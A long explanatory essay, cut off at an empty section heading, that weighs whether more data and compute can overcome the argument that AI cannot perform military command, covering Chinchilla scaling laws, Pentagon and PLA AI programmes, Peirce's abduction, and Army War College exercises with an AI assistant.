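# Whether more data or more compute can overcome the limits of AI in military command

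## The claim that scale cannot fix AI in command

Military command means deciding what a force will do and directing it while it acts. Computers have helped operate weapons and sensors for decades, but whether they can share in command is disputed, and large language models have intensified the dispute. These models are neural networks trained to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions and solve problems. They have become more capable as developers used more data and more compute, which is the number of calculations used to train or run a model. The scaling hypothesis holds that general abilities will keep emerging as models, data and compute grow, without the need for a new theory of intelligence first. On that view, a model that plans a battle badly today may simply be too small.

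*We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (Hunter and Bowen, 2023) argues that AI's limited usefulness in command is "not something that can be solved by more data or more computing power". Cameron Hunter worked on nuclear politics and Bleddyn Bowen on strategic theory and space warfare, both then at the University of Leicester. They argue that war demands abduction, which means forming a hypothesis that would explain what one observes, including a hypothesis nobody has held before. They say that machine learning relies on induction, which means inferring a general pattern from observed cases, and that induction cannot substitute for abduction.

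The claim covers AI that assists with command decisions as well as AI that makes them, and it applies to both tactical decisions, about how to fight an engagement, and strategic ones, about whether, why and to what end to fight. In their notes, Hunter and Bowen call two earlier sceptics, Adam Aycock and William Glenney, "not pessimistic enough" because the pair denied that machines could do strategy but seemed to allow them some tactical sense. The claim still leaves room for some military uses of AI. The topics listed for Angry Planet's podcast interview with Hunter and Bowen, *The Horror of AI Generals Making Command Decisions*, include "the very real military uses of AI" and the line that targeting things is itself a command decision.

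They also limit what they mean by AI to machine learning, or "narrow" AI. In a note that draws on Erik Larson's book *The Myth of AI*, they write that general AI exists only in science fiction and that no known research programme could lead to it. A believer in scaling would answer that making the models bigger is such a programme.

They addressed this argument both to those who fund military AI and to those who theorise about it. In their notes they cite the American defence department's AI strategy of 2018 and the British one of 2022, as well as scholars such as Kenneth Payne and Keith Dear, who expected machines to contribute a good deal to decision-making. But they also repeatedly cite Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who had argued that AI makes humans more important in war.

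### What a commander and a staff do

*The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) explains that commanders need a staff because no one person can absorb the shifting intelligence, the state of friendly units, the terrain and the supplies while decisions keep coming. Armies therefore divide the work among staff sections. Each section keeps a running estimate, a constantly revised judgement of its part of the situation. The staff uses these estimates to develop courses of action, the candidate plans it presents to the commander for a decision.

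In an invented example, a battalion has to cross a river before dawn. It can use a bridge, which is intact but probably under observation, or a ford two kilometres upstream that takes vehicles one at a time. The intelligence section estimates what is on the far bank. The logistics section works out fuel and recovery vehicles. The operations section writes up the bridge and the ford as two courses of action, with timings. The commander may pick one, or reject both because the far bank is too quiet.

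Suppose the same army has now pushed an invader back to the border. It could stop there and offer talks, or cross and try to destroy the enemy's army for good. Its staff can estimate how long the fighting would last and how many casualties there would be. They can't estimate in the same way what a settlement is worth or whether a neutral neighbour would join the war. The decision also belongs to political leaders as much as to generals.

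### How a model learns, and where more compute can go

A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers. To train a language model, engineers give the network a passage with the next word hidden. The network computes a probability for each possible word, then the engineers' software measures the error and adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The process repeats over trillions of words. Further rounds of training reward the model for following instructions or reaching correct answers. After that, the numbers normally stay fixed. When a user supplies a question and any relevant documents, the model computes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time.

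"More data" can mean more training examples or more information at the moment of use. A model can use tonight's satellite picture to locate the enemy's tanks, but it can't learn from that picture how tank battles go.

Extra compute can be used to train, adjust or run a model, and the Pentagon is paying for all three. A larger training run involves more adjustable numbers in the model, more examples and more passes through those examples. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a US House committee about planned national computing centres of 100 megawatts or more to train the largest models on classified data (Stanley, 2026). Smaller regional centres would adjust models to local conditions, and boxes of up to one megawatt would run them near the front, on trucks or ships, even without a connection.

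Compute can also be added at inference, when a model reasons about a single problem. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, has pointed out that a language model performs a limited number of operations per token, and concluded that some tasks require more computation than such a model can perform. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) presents this argument as a challenge to the Pentagon's hopes. The per-token limit is also why models now reason at length before they answer, since generating more tokens lets them perform more operations, though still a finite number.

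The remaining source of data is simulated play, which uses compute to produce it. A system fights imaginary battles, often against copies of itself, and learns from the results. Stanley described a project of this general kind, Ender's Foundry, a simulation environment that draws on data from live exercises and is used to develop new tactics and improve how humans and machines work together.

### Headquarters in late 2026

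The dispute now concerns a real system. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of software agents that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) says in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that these agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. It adds that Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own and that commanders still make every decision. One of the main contractors is Palantir, which also supplies the Maven Smart System, the existing platform for targeting and for a shared picture of operations. A defence intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

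Maven has been used more extensively in actual war. Stanley testified that it had more than 50,000 users, from forward operators to the president, and that targeting steps which once took days now take seconds. Stanley also credited Maven and a companion data platform with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. These are an official's figures for speed and volume, given to the legislators who fund the work. They don't show that anyone chose better targets or that striking them served the war's purpose.

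GenAI.mil is broader and its uses are more routine. It gives the department's workforce access to commercial language models. Google's Gemini became available in December 2025, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and the chatbot Grok were added on 31 August 2026, as reported by Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The new models are cleared for nothing above sensitive unclassified data, so most of the work is paperwork for planning, policy, logistics and administration, including travel forms. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, puts the number of users at 1.5 million. In November the Pentagon renamed the office behind these projects the Super Intelligence Office, though according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), its mission stayed the same.

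China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) keeps its programmes secret, so outsiders rely on tenders, papers and the military press. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, a Georgetown University study of thousands of procurement requests from 2023 and 2024, found that the PLA was seeking AI systems to support decisions, among other things. The closest thing to an AI system that does a staff officer's work is described in a March 2026 paper by Bo Huang and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology. It connects language models to live battlefield data in a command platform for battalion-level operations. According to CW Pakistan, the system identifies the main dangers and shows commanders what information they still lack. The paper presents a research design and does not show that the PLA has fielded the system. Chinese military institutions disagree about how useful the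 Chinese language model DeepSeek would be to them, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

China's public doctrine is divided on whether AI should make command decisions. The Ukrainian report *Chinese military confirms the leading role of artificial intelligence in future wars* (Sizov, 2026) says that Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who directs the army's engineering university, wants algorithms to create optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. The army's own newspaper takes the opposite position. In a keyword search of its archive, *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) counted 45 articles in 2018 that reserved the final decision or the responsibility for a human commander, and 153 in 2025. Articles touching on AI multiplied 2.6 times over the same years, so much of that rise reflects the subject's popularity, but articles reserving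 a role for the commander grew at least as fast as AI coverage overall.

### What "cannot" might mean

People on both sides slide between different claims here, and evidence that settles one of them often leaves another untouched.

The claim that scale cannot fix AI in command may mean that no amount of data or compute would be enough, or only that nobody is likely to have enough. Hunter and Bowen need the stronger meaning, because they place the obstacle in the form of reasoning itself. The failures of present models can't establish that claim, and one clear case of a model doing what they say it can't would badly damage it. Other doubters make a weaker claim. An article in Military Strategy Magazine cites experiments with theatre army staff officers in which language models lacked reliable calculation, real geographical reasoning and long-term memory, and concludes that relying on them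 for higher planning may be unsound "in the near term". This doesn't rule out relying on a later model, or on a present one given calculation and mapping tools. To answer Hunter and Bowen, supporters of scaling need only show that it could work in principle, but to advise a defence ministry they must show that enough suitable data and compute will exist in time.

Replacing a commander is also much harder than assisting one. Richards and Arrington want AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, while the part that coordinates the information and answers for it stays largely intact. Hunter and Bowen's argument about abduction hardly applies if assistance means sorting reports. But it applies with some force if assistance means writing the courses of action, because the machine has then already narrowed what the commander will consider. Hunter and Bowen reject both roles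 for AI, so they have to argue against useful assistance as well as against replacing the commander.

Some objections to either role do not depend on how good the machine is. In Lim's reading, the Chinese army newspaper argues that only a human can bear responsibility for war. No amount of compute makes a model answerable to a court or a party. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, worry that commanders who lean on machine advice lose the judgement they would need to question it. They cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time even when these were demonstrably wrong. Scaling could make this worse, since better advice gives officers fewer reasons to practise doubting it.

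AI in command should be judged against human commanders. Shaheer Ahmad, who restated Hunter and Bowen's case in April 2026 in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, writes that war cannot be "resolved with immense computing power and datasets alone". That is very likely true, but generals haven't resolved it either. An essay for West Point's Modern War Institute cites Tolstoy's harsher view in *War and Peace*, that commanders see patterns on the battlefield where there are none and take credit for accidents. A machine without perfect foresight may still do better than such commanders. Sceptics therefore need to show that AI falls short of real commanders. Optimists need to show that it matches good ones under the same conditions, which is harder than outperforming a tired staff on a tidy problem. The standard is lower where the available officers are weaker. Lim reports a thesis by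 three American analysts that Beijing may turn to decision-support systems to make up for officers it considers weak and inexperienced.

### Who expects machines to overtake commanders

In *Humanity's Last Order*, James Lacey (2026) makes the boldest of the recent forecasts. Lacey expects AI to control military operations entirely in wars after 2030, at least in the decisive early engagements, and expects any country that keeps humans in the loop, or even supervising the AI, to lose. This forecast depends on artificial general intelligence, which Lacey defines as models that do every cognitive task at least as well as people. Lacey expects it by 2035 even if timelines double. Contributors to War on the Rocks don't go as far. They want advanced AI to shape command decisions at the operational and strategic levels, but they fear that commanders will end up carrying out strategies that may be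 brilliant but that no human can understand.

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, denied that AI could reliably complement humans in judging a strategic environment, let alone replace them. (The OODA loop is a model of decision-making with four steps: observe, orient, decide and act.) *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025), which drew on interviews with British defence practitioners, legal experts and people leading the adoption of AI, also doubts that AI will replace commanders. It does not predict a smooth path, but it expects AI to reshape command posts and even how officers understand their profession.

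Like Hunter and Bowen, Lacey calls today's AI systems, including Maven, narrow and treats a leap to general AI as essential. The two sides disagree about whether any current work could produce that leap.

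## What more data and more compute do to a model

The belief that current methods could produce general ability grew out of an argument about the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), wrote that over seventy years researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge of chess, Go, speech or vision into their programs. This helped for a while, until others overtook them with general methods that used far more computation. Sutton named two such methods, search and learning. Most of his examples are games and recognition tasks, where a computer can automatically check who won or whether a word was recognized correctly.

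A year later, a team led by the physicist Jared Kaplan, working with OpenAI, measured how learning improves with scale. The team trained language models of many sizes and found that their error fell along a smooth curve, called a power law, as size, data and compute grew. On such a curve, every tenfold increase cuts the error by the same fraction.

After OpenAI's GPT-3 picked up new tasks from a few examples in its instructions, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), roughly, that a model that keeps getting better at prediction has to get better at reasoning. In Gwern's account, a model first lowers its error by learning spelling, grammar and common facts. The errors that remain are in passages where the next word depends on following an argument or working out what somebody knows. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, still holds a version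 of this view, writing in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that the biggest models of the day had been trained on too little text for their size. Kaplan's team had advised putting most new compute into size, so that ten times the compute would go to a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models and found that size and text should grow in equal proportion. They traced the difference partly to the earlier team's use of one fixed training length for every model, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. As a test, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable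 numbers in a network), on 1.4 trillion tokens. An older model, Gopher, had used the same compute for 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 per cent for Gopher.

### The formula, worked through

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results with this scaling law:

$$L = E + A/N^{a} + B/D^{b}$$

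L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. It is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. A loss of zero would mean that the model predicted every token correctly with complete certainty. A loss of 1.94 is equivalent to guessing among about seven equally likely tokens.

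N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A/N^a is the error from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the error from its limited text. The constants A and B set how large these errors are, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and text. Compute affects the loss through N and D, because training takes about 6 × N × D operations.

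The 2022 fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. For Chinchilla, limited size adds 0.083 to the floor of 1.69 and limited text adds 0.163, for a loss of 1.94. For a model ten times larger, trained on ten times the text, those terms would fall to 0.038 and 0.086, for a loss of 1.81. This takes a hundred times the compute and halves the error above the floor.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) revised these constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper and fitted the formula again. They found that the 2022 team's fitting software had stopped too early, and that rounding the published exponents had made the fit worse. Their fit gives a floor of 1.82. It also agrees with the roughly 20 tokens per parameter used to train Chinchilla, whereas the 2022 constants imply about 70. The table applies both sets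 of constants to the same cases.

| Case | Loss, constants of Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss, constants of Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times both | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Unlimited size, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.85 | 1.89 |
| 70 billion parameters, unlimited text | 1.77 | 1.90 |
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The third row is the most relevant to the dispute over command. If the text stays the same, a model of unlimited size does no better than one that is ten times larger and has ten times the text, and on the 2022 constants it does worse. Extra compute spent on making the model larger therefore eventually stops helping unless the data grows too. The formula assumes that the model reads fresh text once, so it doesn't cover data that a system generates itself, for instance through self-play.

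The second decimal in these figures is not reliable. The two floors differ by about as much as the whole gain from a hundredfold increase in compute, and the 2022 prediction for the larger model almost equals the newer floor. Extrapolation adds further uncertainty. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to the low-compute runs in the 2022 data and used it to predict the high-compute ones, and the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

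### What the floor is

The floor on a model's loss comes from the part of the data that no model of that data can predict. Suppose somebody trains a model on a record of fair coin tosses. The lowest possible loss is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69 per toss, and another trillion tosses won't lower it. An officer who reads the same record can't predict the tosses any better.

If the clerk also writes down the speed and spin of each coin, a good model can get below 0.69. The floor depends on what the data includes, so it can change even when the coins don't. Fits to different collections of text also give different floors. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to C4, a collection of web pages, which gives a floor of about 1.87, though some of the difference from 1.69 may come from the fitting.

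More cases of the same kind therefore can't lower the floor on a model's error, but more information about each case can. If engagement reports leave out what the enemy commander intended, some outcomes will stay unpredictable however many reports the archive holds. A single captured order that reveals the commander's intent might make one of those outcomes predictable.

### From lower loss to skill at a task

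The loss is an average over text like the training text, and the formula gives no bound on the error when conditions change. For Chinchilla, that text was 45 per cent general web pages and 30 per cent books, and most of the rest was news, code and encyclopedia articles. Suppose that one token in a million came from military operations orders, and that a model's loss on those fell from 5 to zero. Its average loss would fall by 0.000005, too little to notice beside the 0.12 in the worked example. The loss curve therefore can't show whether a model has become very good at operations orders or is still very bad at them.

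So whether lower loss brings greater skill has to be tested separately. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but did worse on four: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. In another collection of 62 tasks, Hoffmann and colleagues found it worse on four as well, including mathematical induction and logical arguments. Advocates of scaling would have hoped for gains in these areas. Later models improved enormously at mathematics, so these results are little guide to what AI can do, but they do show that average loss can fall without improving a particular skill.

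No one can yet predict a model's abilities from the loss curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Any forecast that a model with a given loss will or won't plan a campaign well is therefore a guess.

### Compute spent on one problem

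A second way to scale is to increase inference-time compute, the computation a trained model uses on one problem. Reasoning at length helps because every token the model writes becomes input for the next one, so the model can record an intermediate result, build on it, and revise earlier steps that lead to a contradiction. Developers can also run the model many times on one problem and choose among the answers.

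If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of twenty, and the attempts are independent, a hundred attempts will include at least one correct solution with a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. This helps only if something can identify the correct solution. In mathematics a proof checker can do this, and in software a set of tests often can. Without a checker, a common substitute is to choose the most frequent answer, but if the model's most frequent answer is wrong, more attempts make the system more likely to choose it.

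A headquarters faces some problems whose answers software can check in advance and others whose answers it can't. When a battalion has to cross a river before dawn, software can check whether sixty vehicles will get through a single-lane ford in time, but it can't check beforehand whether the enemy has hidden a company on the far bank. Longer reasoning may still help the software identify the risk of an ambush or propose a patrol, but it can't supply the patrol's report. A human staff given three more hours and no new reports is in much the same position.

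Models learn to use the extra computation well through reinforcement learning, but the loss in the formula is pretraining loss, which is measured after the first, text-predicting stage of training. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

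Figures from two companies show how much that second stage can add. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports them from Kaplan's post. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1, had nearly the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, and the later o3 was barely lower at 0.902. On Anthropic's capability index, which combines many tests into one score, they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet shared a loss of 0.279 while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Reasoning models both train in that stage and reason for longer during the test, so the scores can't show how much each contributes.

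(These losses are lower than those in the worked example because each company measures on its own data. OpenAI uses code from its own codebase, and code is more predictable than ordinary prose. Losses from different companies aren't comparable.)

Developers can use more compute in training to reduce the compute a model needs in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only if the aim is the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. Developers often train a smaller model on far more text per parameter, because a small model takes less compute each time somebody uses it. An army that wants to run a model on a computer in a truck has a strong reason to do the same. The small model can reason for longer on the same electricity, although it may contain less knowledge.

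### Where the gains have come from

For a few years, simply making the predictor bigger, the plain version of the scaling hypothesis, seemed to bring little further improvement. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the switch to reasoning models. Still, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began to climb almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models.

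Pretraining then started improving again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its models and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as confirmation that pretraining has not plateaued. Anthropic's loss curve also steepened in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that the sample of code behind it is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve's shape. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), measures of capability did not speed up to match the loss, and researchers disagree on why.

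Kaplan's post gives reason to doubt that huge new data centres explain the new fall in loss. In the account by 机器之心, Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been so fast in the past few years that it has dominated the growth of capabilities. Algorithmic progress means finding ways to design and train better models with the same compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. For comparison, the larger model in the worked example would take about 6 × 10²⁵. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one training run. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, similarly says that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms and not only from more compute.

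Neither thinks compute has stopped mattering. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for generating synthetic data and for reinforcement learning. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which the pace of software progress depends on research labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. In that model, doubling research compute with the same number of researchers speeds up progress by about 37 per cent.

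Some better algorithms also need scale to be of much use. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that saves a tenth of the compute in a small training run but makes a large run four times as efficient. It is hard to divide that gain between the algorithm and the compute. "Algorithms dominated" is thus a fair description of individual training runs, but it is weak evidence that a laboratory with little compute would have found the same algorithms.

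### "More compute cannot do it" and "AI cannot do it"

A scaling law describes one way of building and training models. A better method changes the constants, so that a model of the same size trained on the same text reaches a lower loss. Hoffmann and colleagues expected this and urged others to find methods with higher exponents. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning improve what a model can do without changing its pretraining loss. So even if more compute cannot overcome a limit with a given method, developers might still find a method that can.

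GPT-4.5, a larger model of the same kind as GPT-4o, scored only 10 points higher on the index, which gives some support to the view that making such a model larger does not make it reason much better. But it would have been wrong to predict in 2024 that AI in general would not reason much better, because o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with nearly the same pretraining loss.

Much of the progress since 2020 came from new methods, so believers in scaling can't count all of it as evidence that size and data are enough. The reasoning models combine learning with a kind of search, which fits Sutton's essay better than the narrow recipe of training ever larger predictors. Learning and search still need a lot of computation, but someone had to work out how to use it. A defence ministry that buys data centres without access to the best methods will get less from them than it would expect from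 the scaling curves.

Taken literally, Hunter and Bowen's sentence about data and computing power doesn't rule out a better algorithm making AI useful in command. They reject that possibility because of their argument about induction and abduction. If that argument is correct, a better training method won't help unless it changes the form of the reasoning. Loss curves can't show whether the argument is correct, because the curves measure how well a model predicts, not what kind of inference it uses.

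## Induction, abduction and the argument from logic

Hunter and Bowen argue from the logic of command, not from the mistakes of present machines. Their argument has five steps:

1. Good decisions in war, tactical and strategic alike, depend on abduction.
2. Machine learning works by induction.
3. Induction cannot do the work of abduction.
4. More data and more compute give a machine only more induction.
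5. So more data and more compute cannot give a machine what command needs.

The abstract of *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* contains all of this except step 4, which the conclusion depends on. Step 4 is easy to overlook, but a system that learns by induction might end up able to do something other than induction.

Much of the argument goes back to Erik Larson's *The Myth of AI*, which Hunter and Bowen credit in their acknowledgements with the "initial spark" for their article. The book came out in 2021, before ChatGPT. According to TechTalks' *Abductive inference*, a review of the book, early AI researchers built systems that deduced conclusions from rules written by programmers, and machine learning later replaced deduction with induction. That left AI without abduction. Hunter and Bowen added the claim that this gap is fatal in war.

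### Three inferences about one riverbank

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce introduced abduction in the nineteenth century and gave it its standard form in lectures in 1903. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) quote the schema in *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of abduction in language models: someone observes a surprising fact, C; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that A is true. For Peirce, deduction proves that something must be so, induction shows that something actually is so, and abduction only suggests that something may be so. He also called abduction "the only logical operation which introduces any new ideas".

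For example, a battalion may have to cross a river before dawn when the far bank is quiet and the villagers who usually fetch water there have not come.

The staff can start with deduction. Enemy companies normally report by radio once an hour, and the battalion's operators, who would hear any report, have heard nothing for six hours. If these premises are true, it is certain that no company on the far bank is reporting as usual. But it doesn't follow that the bank is empty, because a company may have gone silent on purpose.

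Induction draws conclusions about new cases from past ones. Suppose the army has crossed at twenty quiet banks in this war and found eighteen of them undefended. The staff infers that this one is undefended too, with a probability of about 90 per cent. In the eighteenth century David Hume pointed out that nothing guarantees such an inference. It assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, and the only evidence for that is that they have done so before, which is circular. Hunter and Bowen cite an encyclopedia article on this problem. But Hume's doubt applies as much to an officer who expects the bridge to hold because it held yesterday as it does to a machine.

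Abduction starts from the fact that the villagers are missing. If the enemy had cleared them out to hide an ambush, their absence would be expected, so there is reason to suspect an ambush. Igor Douven, whose encyclopedia article on abduction Hunter and Bowen also cite, distinguishes induction, which relies only on observed frequencies, from abduction, which relies on what would explain the evidence.

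Once the staff has a list of explanations, it can weigh them with Bayes' rule:

$$P(H|E) = \frac{P(E|H)\,P(H)}{\sum_i P(E|H_i)\,P(H_i)}$$

P(H) is the probability of an explanation before the new evidence, P(E|H) is the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true, and the sum covers every explanation on the list. Suppose that, based on past crossings, the probability of an ambush is 10 per cent and the probability of an undefended bank is 90 per cent, and that villagers stay away 60 per cent of the time before an ambush and 5 per cent of the time otherwise. If the villagers stay away, the probability of an ambush is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.045), or 57 per cent.

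Now a lieutenant remembers that there is a dam upstream. If the enemy meant to open it, both villagers and soldiers would have left the low ground. Suppose this explanation starts with a probability of 2 per cent, taken from the probability that the bank is undefended, and has a 95 per cent chance of producing the empty waterside. Its probability given the empty waterside is then about 15 per cent, which is plenty of reason to look at the dam before sending sixty vehicles through a ford. Until the lieutenant spoke, the calculation did not include the dam, so no amount of computing could have raised its probability. The strength of Hunter and Bowen's argument is that somebody has to think of an explanation before arithmetic can weigh it.

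The Duke of Wellington said that the whole business of war was finding out what you don't know from what you do, and called this "guessing what was at the other side of the hill". The remark is recorded in the Croker Papers, which Hunter and Bowen cite alongside Douven. Wellington's remark supports a modest version of step 1, that commanders often need abduction, but it doesn't show that every command decision requires it. Working out whether the vehicles will get through the ford in time is deduction, as is much staff work.

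### Whether the forms are really separate

Step 3 depends on a clear distinction between induction and abduction, and philosophers have never agreed on one. Salimi and colleagues explain that both kinds of inference reach conclusions that go beyond the premises and that new evidence can overturn. Gilbert Harman, who introduced the term "inference to the best explanation" in 1965, treated ordinary induction as a special case of it. Others count abduction as a kind of induction. If Harman was right, a machine that performs induction already performs some abduction.

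Another difficulty is that Peirce sometimes described abduction as forming a hypothesis and sometimes as choosing one. Most scholars think he mainly meant forming one. Peter Lipton's later account includes both steps: a reasoner first produces a few candidates and then picks the best. Hunter and Bowen's argument is much stronger about producing candidates than about choosing among them, since a computer can apply Bayes' rule to a list of hypotheses.

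Military writers have stretched the word further. In *The Forge*, Ahmad uses it for dealing with unknown circumstances, chaos and sudden change. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, use it for drawing inferences about problems that have no precedent. These difficulties are real, but they differ from Peirce's. A commander may need only to retreat fast in an unprecedented situation, without forming a new hypothesis, and may need a good hypothesis in a familiar one. The dam, for example, was new to the battalion's staff, but the Germans flooded the Roer in February 1945 to stop an American crossing, and any large collection of military history mentions the flooding.

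### What a system trained by induction can do when it runs

Step 2 is a fair description of training, since fitting a network to trillions of words is induction. But training a model by induction doesn't determine what kind of inference it uses to answer a new question. A child who learns long division from worked examples learns it by induction, but then uses deduction to divide new numbers.

Language models have also gone from induction to deduction. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The work produced 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The models may have found many of those steps by trial and error, with Lean rejecting the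 bad ones, but they still produced a long, valid deduction after the kind of training that Larson, Hunter and Bowen call inductive. So a system trained by one form of inference isn't always confined to it, and Hunter and Bowen would need another reason to think that abduction in particular is out of reach.

One possible explanation for language models' apparent abduction is that their training text is full of human abduction, such as medical diagnoses, detective stories, fault reports and military histories, and they may only be imitating its surface. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) takes a similarly sceptical view, describing the models as stochastic and their abduction as apparent. It grants that they can pick the option that best explains a short story. It also mentions a distinction between weak abduction, which proposes a hypothesis without much commitment,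 and strong abduction, which infers the best hypothesis.

The distinction is useful for command because a staff could benefit from the weak kind alone. If a machine had put the dam on the list, it would hardly matter to the battalion whether the machine had truly reasoned its way there. The battalion would need to know whether the machine would do as well at the next river, in conditions less like anything in the books, and finding out would take tests of its performance.

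### The Army War College exercises

Wilcox and Metcalf offer the most direct military evidence. In a crisis exercise at the US Army War College on 1 July 2025, officers training as Army strategists had to develop American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. They worked with Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. At the end, the lead facilitator remarked that student proposals had stopped addressing Taiwan once it dropped out of the news. Neither the scenario, the students' papers nor Donovan's output had mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that Donovan had only returned language predicted from its training data, and that the situation required abduction, which it could not perform.

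The episode is weak evidence for that conclusion. It involved one model on one occasion, with no control group, so we can't tell how often Taiwan would come up if the same questions were repeated or put to other models. Wilcox and Metcalf call their own evidence "anecdotal and experiential", and they don't report what the students asked the machine.

The students also left Taiwan out, and Hunter and Bowen hold that humans are capable of abduction. Failing to mention Taiwan therefore can't show that a reasoner lacks that ability. The facilitator did better, apparently by comparing this class with earlier ones, which is closer to induction than to abduction.

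The explanation also doesn't fit the mistake. Wilcox and Metcalf say that a model bound to its training data can't come up with what the data lacks. But GPT-4o's training data almost certainly included Taiwan, which is one of the most discussed subjects in writing about conflict between America and China. GPT-4o failed to mention something common and relevant that nobody had asked about. That is a serious fault in a staff officer, but it is different from being unable to form a new idea. Better training, or a standing instruction to list what the plan has overlooked, might well reduce such omissions. GPT-4o also lacked the training in long reasoning that later models received.

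In the second exercise, on 18 July, a team playing a game about US Army Pacific used Donovan as an assistant and asked it for a plan early on. The plan looked sound but didn't account for limits on resources. Thirty minutes into the game the players noticed the flaw, but one of them still deferred to the plan, saying "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. The players had the right hypothesis, that the plan wouldn't work, but Donovan's confident draft made them slower to act on it. A better model would make fewer such errors, but people would still defer to it.

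### Tests of abduction

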